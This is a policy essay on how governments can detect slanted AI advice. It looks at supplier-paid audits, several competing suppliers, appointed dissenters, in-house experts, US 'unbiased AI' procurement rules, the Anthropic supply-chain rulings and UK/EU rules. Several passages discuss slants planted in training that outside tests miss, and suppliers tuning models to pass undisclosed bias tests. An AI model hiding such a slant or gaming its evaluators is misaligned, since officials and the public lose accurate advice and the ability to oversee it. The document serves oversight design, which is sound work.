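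FedRAMP's own reviewers spent 480 hours and 18 technical sessions on the product, then ended the review in October 2023 because Microsoft had not supplied the diagrams they wanted. A new team concluded in 2024 that there was a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised the product anyway that December, largely because agencies were already using it. The office has since shrunk to about two dozen employees, with an annual budget of $10 million. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that its products meet the requirements.

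The same could easily happen with AI advice. A supplier that pays for its own neutrality certificate will avoid strict auditors. Once 50,000 officials depend on the system, an unfavorable report will come too late to matter. Slant in policy memos is also harder to demonstrate than a missing encryption diagram.

There is good experimental evidence that changing who pays auditors changes what they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other teams recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed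 several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

Audits also deter misconduct. For *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) told randomly chosen Indonesian villages that a government agency would definitely audit their road projects, when the usual chance was 4%. Unexplained spending fell by about eight percentage points. Those auditors could dig up the road and measure the gravel, but policy advice leaves no comparable physical evidence to check.

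The work of independent fiscal offices is closer to policy advice. Frankel's study of budget forecasts found that governments were usually too optimistic, but that Chile's official forecasts were not, even during booms. Panels of outside experts there supply the key assumptions about growth and copper prices. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone*, found less optimistic bias in euro countries where an independent institution produced budget forecasts. Countries that want honest forecasts may also be more likely to set up such institutions, so the institutions may not explain all of the difference.

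Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy or survival. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility repeatedly overestimated how fast productivity would grow. Hungary's government stripped its fiscal council of staff and funding at the end of 2010, after the council had criticised the government's budget plans.

Governments can also bypass an independent oversight body. In September 2022 British ministers announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, and investors treated the missing forecast as a bad sign. An audit body for AI advice would gain similar protection if it were expected to report on a fixed schedule, because people would then notice a missing report. It would also need to choose its own cases, at random and without warning, so that neither the supplier nor the ministry could steer it toward harmless ones.

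### Several suppliers

When a ministry buys from more than one supplier, auditors can investigate where the suppliers' advice differs, and the ministry can leave a supplier it no longer trusts. FedRAMP's reviewers lacked the second benefit because refusing to authorise the product would have disrupted every agency already using it.

Some British government departments have different AI suppliers. Marsh reports that the Cabinet Office was moving to Google's Gemini while the Ministry of Justice had a deal to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT. Each official still gets only one system, but a central team could put the same 500 questions to both and look for consistent differences.

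Consulting a second model helps less if the models share their errors, as many did in the tests by Kim and colleagues, and it doesn't help at all if both products run on the same model. A ministry can ask suppliers which model they use, but to find shared errors it would have to compare the models' mistakes itself. Laboratory evidence from human advisors is moderately encouraging. Two biased advisors improved a mock legislature's decisions, although they didn't reveal everything they knew.

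### An appointed opponent

After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, an official inquiry criticised Israeli military intelligence for clinging to a theory that Egypt was not ready to attack. Military intelligence then created a unit to argue against prevailing assessments. The unit still existed in October 2023, when Hamas surprised Israel. The 2023 failure shows that having an official dissenter doesn't oblige anyone to act on the dissent, but it doesn't show whether the unit was useless, because nobody knows how many errors it had prevented.

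In a one-time exercise in 1976, the CIA had outside critics write a rival assessment of Soviet strategy. The critics, known as Team B, had been picked for their pessimism about Soviet intentions. They expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. Critics chosen for a known slant can expose gaps in the official view, but they can also replace one slant with another, especially when they have political backing.

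Controlled studies are more favourable. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. However, *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that groups produced more and better ideas when someone really disagreed with them than when someone played devil's advocate.

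That finding weakens the case for the cheapest version of this arrangement, in which a second AI system argues against extending the battery subsidy, because the system would only be playing a role. It might still find the two missing evaluations, which would be useful even if no one thought its opposition was sincere. But a finance ministry that wants the money back would be a better opponent, provided it can see the memo and the choices behind it.

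### Experts who can redo the work

An office with its own economists can repeat a sample of analyses from scratch, which is the only check that doesn't depend on the supplier's cooperation. FedRAMP's experience supports this. One of its reviewers told Justice Department officials that each time the team had seen inside a black box, it had "uncovered an issue". These experts found real gaps, but their office then approved the product anyway.

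Keeping such experts motivated is a separate problem. In *Collective Decision-making and Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) argue that the US House of Representatives often restricts amendments to its own committees' bills because expertise takes effort, and a committee has less reason to make that effort if the full House will rewrite its bill. By limiting amendments, the House gets a better-informed bill but accepts that it will be somewhat closer to the committee's preferences.

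The battery budget example illustrates the incentive, with full adoption of the unit's figure standing in for the limit on amendments. An in-house unit that wants €4 million more than the official must decide whether to study the subsidy. Its own expected loss, on the scale used earlier, changes as follows:

| | Loss without study | Loss with study | Most it will pay to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit only advises | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.070 |
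| The official adopts its figure | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 |

If studying the subsidy costs the unit 0.075, the unit will study it only when it expects the official to use the result. In that case, the official's loss is 0.0016 instead of 0.083.

The argument works only if the unit's aims are close to the official's. Krehbiel's *Are Congressional Committees Composed of Preference Outliers?* (1990) found that few committees differed much from the whole chamber, though researchers using other measures have found more that do. A ministry's reviewers also need some influence on decisions, because a review unit that ministers routinely ignore will probably stop looking for missing evaluations.

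### US procurement rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only those language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget's implementing memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the requirements in May.

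The memorandum sorts the information that suppliers must provide into two tiers. Agencies must always ask for:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data
- guides for users
- a way for users to report bad outputs

None of these would reveal an instruction to favour a client in the battery industry. The second tier might, because it includes system prompts, changes made by resellers, and the results of bias tests such as paired prompts. But agencies can choose whether to ask for it. The memorandum suggests they might want more documentation for public-facing systems, and a tool for drafting ministerial briefings is not one.

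It also exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. A commentary in Lawfare criticised it for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and giving existing contracts a "free pass". The second criticism is slightly overstated, because under the policy agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and before extending them at the latest.

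GSA has turned the principles into a contract clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026 but still awaits formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty. The government may run automated tests for bias and other faults, and may suspend a model at any time.

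The clause gives a contractor seven days to report a material change that makes outputs materially more biased or less truthful. It allows 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a note from the law firm Wiley. An honest supplier would report an accidental slant under these rules, but a supplier that slanted its model on purpose would have to report itself.

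The June draft had some stronger provisions. Venable (2026), another law firm, describes a requirement to give at least 30 days' notice before planned material changes, which would leave time to test a new version before officials relied on it. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* adds that the draft named system prompts, fine-tuning and retrieved documents as routes for ideological content. The draft also let the government test without warning, using benchmarks it need not disclose in advance. This secrecy makes it hard for a supplier to train a model to pass the test, but also for anyone else to judge whether the test is fair.

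Proposals in Congress would go further by placing evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator who can inspect training data and internal tests could look for a planted slant that no outside test would find. But evaluators who work inside a company for years might come to share its point of view, a familiar risk with bank supervisors.

### Two rulings on one supplier

A dispute over Claude has turned a supplier's influence on its own model into a legal question. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and two courts reached opposite results.

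On 25 September 2026, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude posed a security risk. They noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the department had also disagreed over whether Anthropic's contractual bans covered a military operation then under way overseas. That dispute left the department unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended".

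A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California had ruled the other designation unlawful, finding that the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism. A Pentagon memo had warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might hide biases. But nothing in the record explained why testing each model before use would miss such biases, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

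The rulings conflict partly because they involve different statutes. The statute in the appeal covers manipulation by "any person", while the Pentagon's instructions on the other statute's predecessor describe sabotage by foreign intelligence, terrorists or other hostile elements. The appeals court also found that the department had given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, whereas Lin found that it had acted without the required process.

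The reasoning in both cases applies to slanted advice, although neither case was about it. The appeals court is right that a developer's training shapes what a model does after delivery, which is true of every developer. However, users can see when a model refuses a request, but not when it slants a memo. Lin relied on fixed versions and independent tests, which are the right kind of evidence, but they are stronger evidence against sabotage in the middle of an operation than against a slant that was trained in earlier and appears only on certain topics.

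The appeal ruling may also discourage openness. Anthropic had stated its restrictions in its contracts, and the dispute over them ended in its exclusion, so another supplier might decide to say less about how it shapes its models. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling broadens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

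The appeal ruling may not last. Morse argued in November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

The episode also shows how quickly a government can drop a supplier. Within about a week of the president's order in February 2026, agencies including the Treasury and the personnel office had cut off Claude. Such speed is useful if tests reveal a slant, but no test of Claude's advice had prompted this order, and agencies lost one of the few independent systems they could have compared the others with.

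### British and European rules

British and European rules concentrate on the official who uses the system. Britain's *AI Playbook* requires "meaningful human control at the right stages" and tells officials to review and validate what AI produces. Marsh objects that this assumes the reviewer can tell what the AI contributed, and that an official could satisfy the rule by skimming a memo and approving it. Britain also publishes records of algorithmic tools used in government, but these don't include the prompts that officials type.

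German federal guidelines call for traceable results and advise officials to try several prompts, but they let each authority decide which steps to hand over to AI. Switzerland's federal AI competence centre says officials must always be able to justify decisions based on AI. This requirement is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because most analysts in Anthropic's experiment justified their slanted choices with arguments the agent had supplied.

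The EU's AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. A ministry would struggle to prove the technique, the distortion and the likely harm for a memo that leaves out two evaluations. The Act's strict duties on logging and human oversight apply to a list of high-risk uses, which does not include policy advice to ministers. The Act also requires organisations that use AI to train their staff in it, but Marsh noted in April 2026 that a proposed reform, the Digital Omnibus, might shift that duty to governments and the European Commission.

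American rules therefore require more of the supplier, while European rules require more of the reader. Readers rarely noticed slant in the experiments, so the American emphasis is more promising for detection, but the most useful disclosures are optional.

### When the government chooses the slant

A government that can require AI models to be neutral can also decide what counts as neutral. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that testing models for bias is hard to criticise. But she objects to the clause's phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which could let officials label a view ideological and refuse to work with any company whose model expresses it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks that even a demand for "objectivity" leaves room for an administration to push its agenda,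 though less than earlier drafts did.

A slant of this kind would be unusually hard to detect from inside government because it would agree with what ministers already say, so few officials would complain. Nobody would have to order it, because a supplier that can lose its contract at any time, based on tests it can't see, has good reason to guess what the government wants to hear and train its model to say it.

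One reply is that disclosure rules differ from content rules. China's requirement that chatbots uphold "core socialist values" is a content rule, because it fixes what the answer must favour. A rule requiring suppliers to show their system prompts to an auditor doesn't favour any answer. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* makes a similar point about the US memorandum, which requires information and bans no particular model. The executive order even permits developers to build in partisan judgments if these are "readily accessible to the end user".

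The distinction is sound, but US policy falls on both sides of it. The memorandum directs agencies to make the relevant requirements material to payment, so that they can end a contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. The government then uses the information to enforce a standard of neutrality that it also interprets.

Its disclosure list is also lopsided. The optional tier covers changes a supplier made to comply with the rules of any government except the US federal government, including those of China or California. No item covers changes made to please the federal government. A neutral rule would cover instructions from every government, including the buyer's own. It would also assign the tests to a body that ministers can't direct and require the benchmarks to be published after use.

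Ratings of the evidence for each arrangement are necessarily rough, because almost all of it comes from human advisors or from settings other than government AI:

| Arrangement | Condition it protects | Strength of evidence | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording a view before consulting the AI | A baseline that shows what the advice changed | Moderate: experiments show less reliance on AI, right or wrong | Officials write the "first view" after seeing the advice |
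| Logs and outcome records | Enough comparable cases to test | Moderate: scored intelligence forecasts show it can be done | Officials use AI off the record, or nobody reads the logs |
| Control over versions and system prompts | The system tested is the system used | Weak: in use at US defence agencies, but nobody has measured its effect on detecting slant | Slant is already in the model when the ministry freezes it |
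| Several suppliers | Independent answers to compare, and a way out | Moderate in laboratory studies, weaker for AI models | The models share the same lean |
| Appointed opposing case | Someone looks for what the advice left out | Mixed: good in experiments, poor in some intelligence cases | The dissent becomes a ritual, or brings its own slant |
| Random audits by a body with its own budget | Honest reporting of what tests find | Strong for pollution and spending audits, moderate for budget forecasts | The government cuts the budget or ignores the findings |
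| In-house expertise | The ability to judge without the supplier's help | Moderate: case evidence and theory | Staff cuts, or experts whose work changes nothing |
| Duty to disclose standing instructions | Auditors can separate the deployer's influence from the model's | Weak: a few incidents | Slant moves into training or undisclosed code |
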